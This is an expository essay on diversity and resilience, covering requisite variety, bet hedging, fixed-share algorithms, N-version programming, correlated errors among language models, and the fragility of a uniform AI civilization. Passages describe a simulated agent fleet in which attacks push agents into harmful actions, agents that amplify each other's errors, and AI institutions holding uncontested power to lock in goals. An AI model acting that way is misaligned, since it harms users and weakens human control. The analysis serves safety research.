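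Ashby's law is often extended from the variety of responses to the variety of people. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a page about Ashby's book, argues that, as a matter of arithmetic, a homogeneous leadership group cannot regulate a varied organization, though it also acknowledges limits to such readings. The arithmetic, however, applies to responses. It is often plausible that ten leaders with similar backgrounds have fewer responses among them than ten with different backgrounds, but showing this would require looking at what the leaders notice and do.

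Ashby also used the law to argue that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". That figure is right for the variety one person can take in and act on. But Ashby's own theory also explains how a ruler can achieve more, by setting a goal and leaving other regulators to pursue it. The regime's capacity then includes the variety of everyone who carries out orders, and the ruler's power depends on how well they do so.

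Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects to the law itself, calling it "a limited tautology" and warning that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since his 1956 book states that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No experiment could refute the proof, but whether a real system meets the assumption about columns is an empirical question. Dewhurst's warning would apply to a designer who forgot about buffering and added responses when a thicker wall would have been cheaper.

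For a camera or a ship, an engineer can list the disturbances and check the assumption. Graham Berrisford's *Ashby’s law of requisite variety* stresses that an observer must first decide which variables matter to the goal and which of their values call for action. It regards applying the law to institutions and nations as more art than science. Two observers who made different lists for the same country could disagree about whether its government had enough variety. The list would also go out of date. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that norms, beliefs and knowledge change in ways a system's designer may not see, so a society with enough variety now may not have enough later.

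## Environments whose odds change, and the risk of extinction

A list of disturbances can go out of date because new kinds appear or because familiar ones become more or less common. In both cases the environment is nonstationary, meaning that its probabilities change over time. Cohen's seed model assumes a stationary environment, in which the share of good years never changes. When the odds do change, how well a lineage or a planner can cope depends on the kind of change, because past records help a great deal with some kinds and hardly at all with others.

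### What the past can teach

Fixed odds are the easiest case, because anyone who counts good and bad years gets closer to the true frequency over time. If four years in five are good, a century of records will typically give the frequency to within four percentage points, and ten thousand years of records will give it to within 0.4. A lineage that hedges using a slightly wrong estimate loses little.

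Conditions can also switch among known regimes. For example, a climate might alternate between a wet regime in which 80% of years are good and a dry one in which 40% are. A planner can learn from records of many switches what the regimes are and how long each tends to last, but still has to notice when a switch has happened. A bad year is three times as likely in the dry regime as in the wet one, and a good year is half as likely. Five typical years of the dry regime, three bad and two good, therefore multiply the odds that the dry regime holds by 3³ × (½)², or 6.75. At that rate, a planner who began 99% sure that the wet regime still held would need about 12 years to think the two equally likely. A plant lineage that kept germinating 78% of its seeds through those 12 years would shrink by more than half.

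Gradual drift is harder because old records become misleading. Suppose the chance of a good year is near 50% and wanders up or down by about one percentage point a year. An average over the last ten years is too noisy, and one over the last thousand is mostly out of date. The best simple average covers about the last 90 years, and it will still typically be wrong by seven or eight points. A longer record doesn't reduce that error. If the drift has a steady direction, a planner can learn the trend and project it for as long as it lasts.

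There is almost no evidence about conditions that nobody has seen before. If a disaster had a 0.3% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5% chance of a thousand years passing without it. A thousand quiet years can therefore establish with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 0.3%. A civilization needs a yearly risk below seven in ten million to have an even chance of lasting a million years, and establishing that with the same confidence would take more than four million quiet years. Even that calculation assumes the odds stay fixed. Records also cannot show which response to an unseen disaster would work.

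### Speed, predictability and tipping points

Evolution tends to produce different strategies at different speeds of environmental change. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated populations of 5,000 animals in a temperature that rises and falls in a regular cycle. Each animal lives for five time steps and has some insulation, such as a thick coat. The better its insulation matches the temperature, the more offspring it leaves. Seven genes determine how much insulation it grows, whether it responds to a cue about the coming temperature, whether it keeps adjusting as an adult, and whether its genotype can produce two different forms. If two animals' insulation matches the temperature equally well, one that responds to cues leaves fewer offspring than one that doesn't.

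The team varied the number of generations per cycle and the reliability of the cue, and ran 100 populations for 50,000 generations under each combination. The animals evolved to adjust their insulation throughout life when cues were reliable and the temperature changed quickly. They adjusted it only once, while growing up, when cycles were slower, because later adjustments no longer produced a net gain in fitness.

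Where cues were unreliable, the outcome depended on speed:

- When each animal lived through the whole range of temperatures, all of them evolved the same middling insulation, which is conservative bet hedging.
- When each animal met only part of the cycle, genotypes evolved that produced heavily and lightly insulated offspring at random, which is diversifying bet hedging.
- When a cycle took very many generations, ordinary mutation and selection kept up with it, a little behind the temperature. Botero and colleagues call this adaptive tracking.

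Next they let population size vary, so that badly matched populations shrank, and changed the speed or predictability of the cycle. Populations usually survived even large changes if their strategy still suited the new conditions. They were much more likely to die out when the new conditions required a different strategy, even if the change was slight. In one example, predictability fell from 0.3 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is hardly visible in a plot of the cues and temperatures, but populations that relied on the cues began to decline at once, and most died out before the necessary mutations arose.

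Botero and colleagues give two reasons for these collapses. Some new conditions, especially fast and unpredictable change, are dangerous for any population. But populations also died out in conditions no harder than the old ones, because a new strategy required changes in many genes at once and a shrinking population produces few mutations. Populations usually managed to go from lifelong adjustment to a single adjustment, which requires few genetic changes, but replacing cue-following with bet hedging requires many. Even moving from conservative to diversifying bet hedging was dangerous.

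The exact boundaries depend on details of the model. For example, when Botero and colleagues doubled the penalty for responding to cues, the animals needed more reliable cues before responding was worthwhile. The model also covers only one trait and one kind of disturbance, but its broad pattern agrees with some other work. *Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments* (Ardaševa, Gatenby and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier model by Müller and colleagues in which fast fluctuations favoured a form suited to average conditions, slow ones favoured two separate specialists, and bet hedging did best in between. In the 2019 paper's own model, two populations compete for a nutrient and differ only in how often random variation arises. The less variable population wins when nutrient levels swing slowly and slightly, and the more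 variable one wins when the swings are large and fast.

The speed of environmental change can matter as much as its size. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) finds that rapid change can push an ecosystem into a different state under less stress than it would normally take. High variation in traits makes this less likely because it allows faster evolution.

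### Keeping a minimum share of every option

Selection removes whatever is doing badly at the moment. Suppose type A doubles each round while type B stays level, and the two start in equal numbers. After 100 rounds B's share is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion, so in any real population B is gone. With room for only a trillion individuals, the last B disappears at around the fortieth round. When conditions later reverse, so that B would double while A stays level, no Bs are left to multiply.

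Learning algorithms that multiply each option's weight by its success have the same problem. Warmuth (2010), in *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates*, explains that they learn very fast because the weights of good options grow exponentially, but that they also wipe out the other options too quickly. Warmuth finds parallels between some of the remedies used by computer scientists and those found in nature.

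One remedy is the fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed for a forecaster who combines the predictions of several "experts" when different experts are best at different times. An expert here can be any source of predictions, and the same mathematics applies to types of organism or ways of investing. Let *w* be an option's share at the start of a round, *x* the factor by which it grows during the round, and *n* the number of options. The update has two steps:

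v = wx / (sum of wx over all options)

new w = (1 − β)v + β/n

The first step is ordinary selection, in which options that grew faster than average gain share. In the second step, every option gives up a fraction β of its share to a common pool, which the algorithm divides equally among all n options. Every option therefore starts the next round with a share of at least β/n. The plants that made 90% of their offspring like themselves and 10% of the other form were following this rule with β at 20%.

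If β is 1% in the example of A and B, B's share settles at about 1% while A is doing well, because selection roughly halves it each round and the pool adds back half a percentage point. The population multiplies by 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.99, each round, which is half a percent less than it would without B. When the advantage reverses, B doubles each round and draws level with A after about seven rounds. The table shows what happens if B's share is larger or smaller.

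| Share held in B | Growth lost per round | Size after 100 rounds, compared with A alone | Rounds for B to draw level after a reversal | Population needed to include ten Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 95% | about 10 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 61% | about 7 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% | about 3 | 100 |

Small losses compound, so even the 1% share leaves the population 39% smaller after 100 rounds than it would have been without B. Making B's share ten times larger shortens the recovery by only three or four rounds. A small share is therefore usually enough if the population can survive a slow recovery.

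### The guarantee and its assumptions

The algorithm comes with a guarantee about how far it can fall behind a planner with perfect hindsight. That planner divides the *T* rounds into *s* stretches and puts everything into the best option for each. Koolen, in *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 9*, gives a version that translates directly into growth:

ln(planner's growth / algorithm's growth) ≤ ln n + (s − 1) ln(n − 1) + (s − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − s) ln(1/(1 − α))

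Here α = β(n − 1)/n is the rate at which share moves from one option to the others. The first two terms are the loss from not knowing which option will be best in each stretch, and the last two are the loss from not knowing when the stretches will begin.

Suppose A is the better type for 100 rounds and B for the next 100. A planner with hindsight would achieve 200 doublings. With β at 1%, the guarantee limits the algorithm's shortfall to about 10 doublings, and the actual shortfall here is about 8.5. Selection without sharing would end 100 doublings short, even if B's numbers could fall below one individual without B dying out.

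The guarantee requires no assumption about probabilities and holds for any sequence of growth factors, including one that an opponent chose to do as much damage as possible. In Herbster and Warmuth's original form, the extra loss is at most proportional to *k* log *n* + *k* log(*ℓ*/*k*), where *k* is the number of switches, *n* the number of options and *ℓ* the number of rounds. Adding options therefore raises this limit only a little, but frequent switches raise it a lot. If the better of two types could change at random every round, the best available guarantee would allow a shortfall of one doubling per round, so in this example it would not guarantee any growth.

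The list of options must also be complete at the start. The algorithm must receive every option's result after each round, including the results of options with hardly any share, and it must be able to move share freely between them. A seed company can do this by planting a small plot of every variety each year and reallocating its fields afterwards, but a company that needed ten years to build up stocks of a variety could not. Finally, β has to suit how often switches occur. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) keeps the basic share rule but adjusts its settings as losses come in.

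The algorithm can do better if the same few regimes keep returning. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) changes the second step so that the pool goes to options in proportion to the shares they held in earlier rounds. An option that was once dominant then recovers faster than one that has never done well. If three options out of a million take turns being best, identifying the right one takes about 1.6 doublings per switch instead of 20, although the guarantee includes twice the loss from timing the switches.

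A further difficulty is whether options that learn should keep learning while another option is in use. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, tested this with artificial data in ten stretches of 100 outcomes. Within each stretch the values rose at one of two rates, each suited to a different expert. Experts that learned from all the data did far worse than experts that learned only from their own stretches, because the other stretches distorted what they learned. A minority type that keeps adapting to the majority's conditions may likewise be of little use when its own conditions return.

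### Final losses and missing options

This kind of guarantee compares a population with the best its options could have achieved, which may still be extinction. Suppose the climate changes so that both A and B shrink by half every round. The planner with hindsight also shrinks by half, so the algorithm stays within its guarantee while a population of a million dies out in about twenty rounds. A third type suited to the new climate would have saved the population, but sharing only redistributes weight among existing types.

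The guarantee can also hold when a single loss leads to extinction. Suppose the reversal kills every A and leaves the number of Bs unchanged for that round. If Bs make up 1% of the population, it drops to a hundredth of its size, a shortfall of less than seven doublings. A population of a billion would have ten million survivors and could recover in about seven rounds of doubling. A population of a thousand would have about ten, and ordinary bad luck might kill them all. In a population of fifty, 1% is half an individual, so there would probably be no Bs to survive.

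The mathematics assumes that later growth can at least partly make up any shortfall. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) notes that when losses are logarithmic, a single round of poor prediction can cause a large loss, with no upper limit. Herbster and Warmuth also give a stronger guarantee that does not weaken as the sequence gets longer, but it applies only if the loss in each round stays below a fixed limit, and extinction breaks that condition. Where extinction is possible, the minimum share has to be large enough for the survivors to rebuild from, and a formula based on growth does not show how large that is.

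### Fastest growth and longest survival

Even if a population has all the right types, the mixture that grows fastest may not be the one that lasts longest. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* shows this in a model with room for 100 individuals. Conditions switch at random between good and harsh, and each spell lasts one unit of time on average. Fast growers multiply at a rate of 1 in good spells and die at a rate of 1 in harsh ones. Slow growers multiply at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1. Individuals cannot change type, and a strategy is the fraction of newborns that are fast growers.

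A population of only fast growers does not grow on average, because its losses in harsh spells cancel its gains in good ones. A population of only slow growers grows at an average rate of 0.05. A mixture grows faster than either, because slow growers survive the harsh spells and most of their offspring can be fast growers, which multiply quickly in the next good spell. Average growth is highest when about 80% of newborns are fast growers, but the risk of extinction is lowest when almost no newborns are.

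In a rough calculation, a population dies out when a harsh spell lasts long enough to reduce it from its full size to less than one individual. For 100 fast growers this takes about 4.6 units of time, and about one harsh spell in 100 lasts that long. For 100 slow growers it takes about 46 units, and only about one spell in 10²⁰ lasts that long. Extinction depends on rare long spells, which have little effect on average growth.

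Larger populations grow at much the same rate but are far less likely to die out. By the same calculation, a harsh spell long enough to wipe out 10,000 fast growers comes only about once in 10,000 spells. This difference in extinction risk affects which strategies evolve. When strategies could mutate in the model, populations of 100 evolved mixtures between the safest and the fastest-growing. Larger populations came close to the 80% mixture that maximizes growth, and smaller ones evolved safer mixtures. A second version of the model used two specialists, each of which died in the other's environment. Growth again peaked at about 80% of one type, but extinction risk was lowest at about 50%, and only much larger populations approached the growth-maximizing mixture.

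The simulations start again whenever a population dies out, and the results are averages over the total time, so strategies that last longer count for more. The results therefore show which mixtures an observer would be likely to find in small populations that are still alive. They don't show that small populations become cautious in time to save themselves, because a single population that happened to start with a risky mixture might die before a safer mutant appeared.

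Large size helps a population survive harsh spells that wear it down, but not a shock that kills every fast grower at once. A large population that has evolved for maximum growth may therefore be poorly prepared for a kind of shock it has not faced before. Some extra safety may be possible with little sacrifice, though, because according to the paper, certain mixtures noticeably reduce fluctuations while barely lowering average growth.

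### Spreading into unknown territory

An expanding population can benefit from a mixture of types even where a settled one would not. Villa Martín, Muñoz and Pigolotti (2019), in *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations*, modelled a population in an environment where favourable and adverse conditions are equally common. A safe type grows at the same rate in both, while a risky type grows faster than the safe type in favourable conditions and slower in adverse ones. In one example, the safe type grows at a rate of 1, and the risky type at 2 in favourable conditions and 0.25 in adverse ones.

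If such a population is settled and well mixed, and its proportions stay fixed, its long-run growth is the average of its growth rates. The risky type averages 1.125, so the best population consists entirely of risky individuals. In this model a mixture is never best for a settled population. A mixture could be best in the plant examples because those populations reproduced once a year, so their long-run growth depended on the product of the yearly averages across the two forms.

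An expanding population advances at a speed proportional to the square root of its growth rate. Doubling the growth rate therefore raises the speed by only 41%, while cutting it to a quarter halves the speed. If conditions change slowly over time, a front of risky individuals advances about 4% more slowly on average than a front of safe ones. The fastest population is one third risky and advances about 1% faster than the all-safe one. With other growth rates, Villa Martín and colleagues found mixtures up to 15% faster than either type alone.

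A mixture is best in a wider range of cases when conditions vary from place to place, because a front crosses adverse ground slowly and so spends more of its time there. With the same growth rates and large patches of each kind of ground, an all-risky front would move about 26% slower than an all-safe one, and the best share of risky individuals falls to about 11%. That mixture would spread faster than an all-safe population by well under 1%. When conditions vary over very short times or distances, good and bad stretches average out before the front can respond, and a single type is best again.

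Villa Martín and colleagues also added the random births and deaths of a finite population, which slowed the front but hardly changed the best mixture. However, they measured success by speed, and both types keep growing even in adverse conditions, so a poor mixture delays the population without destroying it. The territory is unknown only in that the next of two familiar conditions cannot be predicted. Ground on which neither type could grow would stop the front whatever the mixture.

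## Why copies fail together and how diversity lowers the risk

Copying a design many times protects it well against some dangers and not at all against others. Suppose a company runs the same AI system at three sites, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. Copies also protect against random errors. If each of three copies independently corrupts one stored figure in a thousand, two or more will corrupt the same figure only about three times in a million, so a majority vote nearly always recovers the correct figure.

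A design flaw is different, because every copy has it. If the system misreads a certain kind of instruction, all three copies misread it, and a vote among them confirms the mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because of something they share. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but that design faults in software are not necessarily independent. Spare hardware can share a weakness too. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

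### The effective number of independent units

Most real groups fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent units. Suppose *n* units each have results with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent units it would be σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore only as steady as a smaller group of independent units, whose size is the effective number:

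effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten units count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand or a million count as 2.0. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Ten units with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3, so they are steadier than a million with a correlation of 0.5.

Although the effective number is a good guide to averages, such as a total harvest or a vote, it is a poor guide to the chance of losing everything, because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more. In the following example, designs A, B and C face four equally common kinds of shock.

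| Shock | Designs lost in the first world | Designs lost in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both worlds, each design fails in half of the shocks and each pair fails together in a quarter of them, as would happen if the designs failed independently. Comparing the designs only in pairs therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds, even though the first never loses all three designs at once and the second loses all three in a quarter of the shocks.

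### A common-cause model

A simple model separates shared risk from independent risk. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of failing in a given shock, and a tenth of that risk comes from a cause that strikes every design at once. The shared cause then has a probability *c* of 0.005. When it doesn't strike, each design fails independently with probability *q*, which has to be about 0.0452 to bring the total to 5%. The chance of losing all *n* designs is

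P(n) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The chance is 5% with one design, 0.70% with two and 0.51% with three, and it never falls below 0.5%. The second design lowers it by 4.3 percentage points, the third by about 0.2, and all further designs together by less than 0.01. The table shows how these chances depend on the size of the shared part.

| Share of each design's risk that strikes all designs | One design | Two | Three | Ten |
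|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 0.013% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 5% | 0.30% | 0.062% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.70% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.56% | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| All of it | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Once there are a few designs, reducing the risk they share helps more than adding another design. With three designs and a tenth of the risk shared, adding seven designs would lower the chance of total loss from 0.51% to 0.50%. Halving the shared risk would lower it to 0.26%.

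The correlation between any two designs in the main example is about 0.095, so a large group counts as about ten independent units under the effective-number formula. Ten independent units would almost never fail together, but this group fails together once in 200 shocks.

A second design can be useful even if it is much worse than the first. If the second failed in 30% of shocks and the first in 5%, with the same shared cause, the chance of losing both would be 1.8%, still far below the first design's 5%. But the survivor must be able to take over the work of the design that failed. Shared causes also include things outside the designs, so two quite different minds can fail together if they depend on the same power grid, chip factory or supervisor.

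### Insurance in ecosystems and salmon runs

Ecologists have a similar idea, the insurance hypothesis, about why ecosystems with many species may be steadier. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment*, used a mathematical model in which each species' productivity varies over time. In it, extra species reduced the swings in total productivity and could also raise its average.

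Suppose each species' potential output in a given year is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the species that does best takes over the ground that year. Average output is 0.50 with one species, 0.67 with two and 0.83 with five, while the standard deviation falls from 0.29 with one species to 0.14 with five. If every species instead keeps a fixed share of the ground, adding species reduces the variation but leaves the average at 0.50. The gain in average output therefore depends on the best species' ability to expand quickly. Both the higher average and the smaller variation depend on the species responding differently to the same conditions, and Yachi and Loreau found that each additional species contributes less than the one before.

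The sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska are a well-measured example of diversity lowering risk within a single species. Salmon return to their birthplace to spawn, and Scientific American reported that the populations differ because these home waters vary. In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) analysed five decades of records. They estimated that if the several hundred populations were a single one, yearly returns would vary 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have to close about ten times as often.

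Because the salmon populations are partly synchronized, several hundred of them steady the total only about as well as five independent populations of equal size would. This estimate assumes that variability means the standard deviation, so dividing it by 2.2 divides the variance by about 4.8. They all also spend part of their lives in the ocean, so a large change there could harm every population at once.

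Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, compared nine Bristol Bay sockeye salmon populations whose fish varied in how long they spent in fresh water and at sea. The more varied populations tended to grow more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods, and their growth was steadier throughout. The pattern resembles bet hedging, although a correlation across nine populations cannot establish that the variety caused the difference.

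A group can lose this protection without losing any of its members. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* that more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations they studied in the Snake River basin had become more synchronized over 40 years. Hatchery breeding increased over the same period. The Bristol Bay sockeye, which people have disturbed less, showed no such trend. If the correlation among 30 populations rose from 0.2 to 0.6, their effective number would fall from 4.4 to 1.6, even if all 30 survived.

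### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers have tried to create diversity on purpose. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests,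 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The published counts of joint failures are enough to calculate how much a second or third program would have helped, averaged over every possible pair and trio.

| Programs in use | Tests per million on which all fail | The same if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 702 | 702 |
| Two | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

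Adding a second program reduced total failures about 54-fold. But assuming that the programs fail independently underestimates joint failures 36-fold for pairs and about 7,000-fold for trios. Still, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed any one test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programs with shared faults came from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. People who have never met can find the same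 part of a problem difficult, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson stressed that it did not prove N-version programming useless. Some of the method's supporters criticized the work, but according to Shape of Code, other researchers replicated the result, though the share of common faults varied. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm that versions fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare, because the joint failures that would disprove independence are rarer still.

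In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs to the original specification, 23 each in the languages Pascal, Python and Rust. Shape of Code gives the number of joint failures in a million tests, with the number that independence predicts:

| Authors and language | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
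|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but a larger part of their remaining risk was shared, at least in Pascal and Rust. The totals are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that switching languages added little diversity.

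### Shared errors among AI models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, a second model therefore catches a smaller proportion of the first one's remaining errors. Joint failures don't necessarily become more common, because better models also make fewer mistakes.

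Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy comes from some items being hard for everyone. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people count as four to six independent judges on this task and two similar ones.

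Forecasting gives a similar contrast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

Chen found a correlation of 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for answers from six different models of similar accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models with publicly available weights, using simple classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. These studies used different tasks, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

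| Units compared | Correlation of errors | Largest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Three models making forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Six models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Nine models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Models of one family, internal activity (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 2.8 |
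| Models of different families, internal activity (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 3.8 |

Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint errors, because accuracy matters as well. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models from one family that are each wrong 25% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, are both wrong 13.0% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 11.1%. But if the replacement is wrong 35% of the time, both are wrong 14.1% of the time, which is more often than the original pair. Gorbett and colleagues found hardly any overall benefit from mixing families. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims with one type of classifier and 8.4% with another, while pairs from different families accepted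 8.9% with both types.

Chen also measured how often every model in a large group fails on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, the best of 67 models was wrong 16.4% of the time, and all 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. An estimate from the models' pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Chen explains the gap with a statistical model like the one above, in which every AI model fails on some problems and the models err independently on the rest. The share of problems on which every model fails is uncertain, because only 17 were observed, and it depends on the task. On multiple-choice science questions, where a weak model may guess correctly, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them.

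A right answer somewhere in the group is useful only if someone can recognize it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was correct on 98.4% of questions. The best model was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. Plants suited to a drought survive it without anyone having to identify them, but an institution has to judge between advisers who disagree, and counting votes may favour an error that many of them share.

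### A simulated fleet and a shrinking pool of knowledge

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated AI agents that handle customer operations and can lose money. They calculated the reserve each agent would need to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. An agent on its own would need $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each would need only $153, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across the fleet. If all 256 ran on one base model, each would need $782, about five times as much as in the independent fleet.

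These amounts depend on parameters that Nagaraj and Lee chose for illustration. In their simulation, an attack or other event disrupts about 3% of working sessions, and a factor shared by the whole fleet makes disruptions tend to coincide. A disrupted agent is far more likely to take harmful actions at each step, recovers less of the money and does more widespread damage. A weaker shared factor would bring the cost for the shared-model fleet closer to $153. The simulation shows how a shared factor limits the benefit of having many agents, but it does not estimate the risk of any real fleet. Nagaraj and Lee add that deliberate attackers make the problem worse, because finding a flaw in the shared model takes the same effort whether ten agents use it or ten thousand, while the reward grows with the fleet.

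Sameness can also do gradual damage. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied models that learn from text written by models. A model that trains on its own output can lose information and then have no source from which to recover it. Hodel and West divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled what the models wrote, redistributed it as training material, and repeated this for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted real text.

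One model trained on all the data did best at first, because each model in a larger group had less to learn from, but the single model's performance then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, and with a larger type of model the best number rose to 16. Mixing in 10% real text each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number. Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn something from another model's text even when the model that wrote it would learn nothing new from it. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and differed only in their training text, so the best number for large systems could be quite different.

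### Copies in different roles

Copies in different jobs may meet different dangers. A misleading blueprint may mislead a copy that inspects bridges but never reach one that negotiates contracts. The tests of shared error described above gave every model the same questions, so they do not measure how often copies in different roles would fail together. Even Chen's correlation of 0.80 comes from one model answering the same questions repeatedly, so its answers could differ only by chance. The correlation might be considerably lower for copies in different roles.

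Giving copies different roles can reduce only the risk that depends on a copy's situation. If half of a design's 5% risk came from flaws that affect it in every role, the chance of losing all copies would stay at 2.5% or more, however many roles there were. Using three separate designs with a tenth of their risk in common would lower that chance to about 0.5%.

Contact between copies can also undo the benefit of separate roles. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Nagaraj and Lee show in theory that agents which defer to one another more under stress can begin to fail together even if they run on different models. Adding more designs would not solve that problem, because the agents' influence on one another causes it.

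## The argument that a uniform AI civilization is fragile

When one company's AI system fails at every site, people or other companies can usually help repair the damage. A uniform AI civilization would have no outsiders to turn to. The argument that this makes it fragile has four premises:

1. Shocks that nobody foresaw will come.
2. Some of them will strike something that all the copies share, such as their software, beliefs, reasoning habits or values.
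3. A different mind design would sometimes survive such a shock and rebuild.
4. The identical minds would not find the missing response in time.

The argument needs all four, and the size of the danger depends on the product of their probabilities. Suppose that a fifth of shocks threaten something all the copies share, and that the copies fail to find a response to a quarter of those. Suppose also that a civilization with three designs would survive nine in ten of the shocks that destroy a uniform one. Uniformity would then be fatal in 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 4.5%, of shocks. These numbers are invented and leave out any wars that uniformity might prevent, but halving any one of the probabilities would halve the danger.

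### The case for stability

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the main opposing case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it held uncontested military and economic power.

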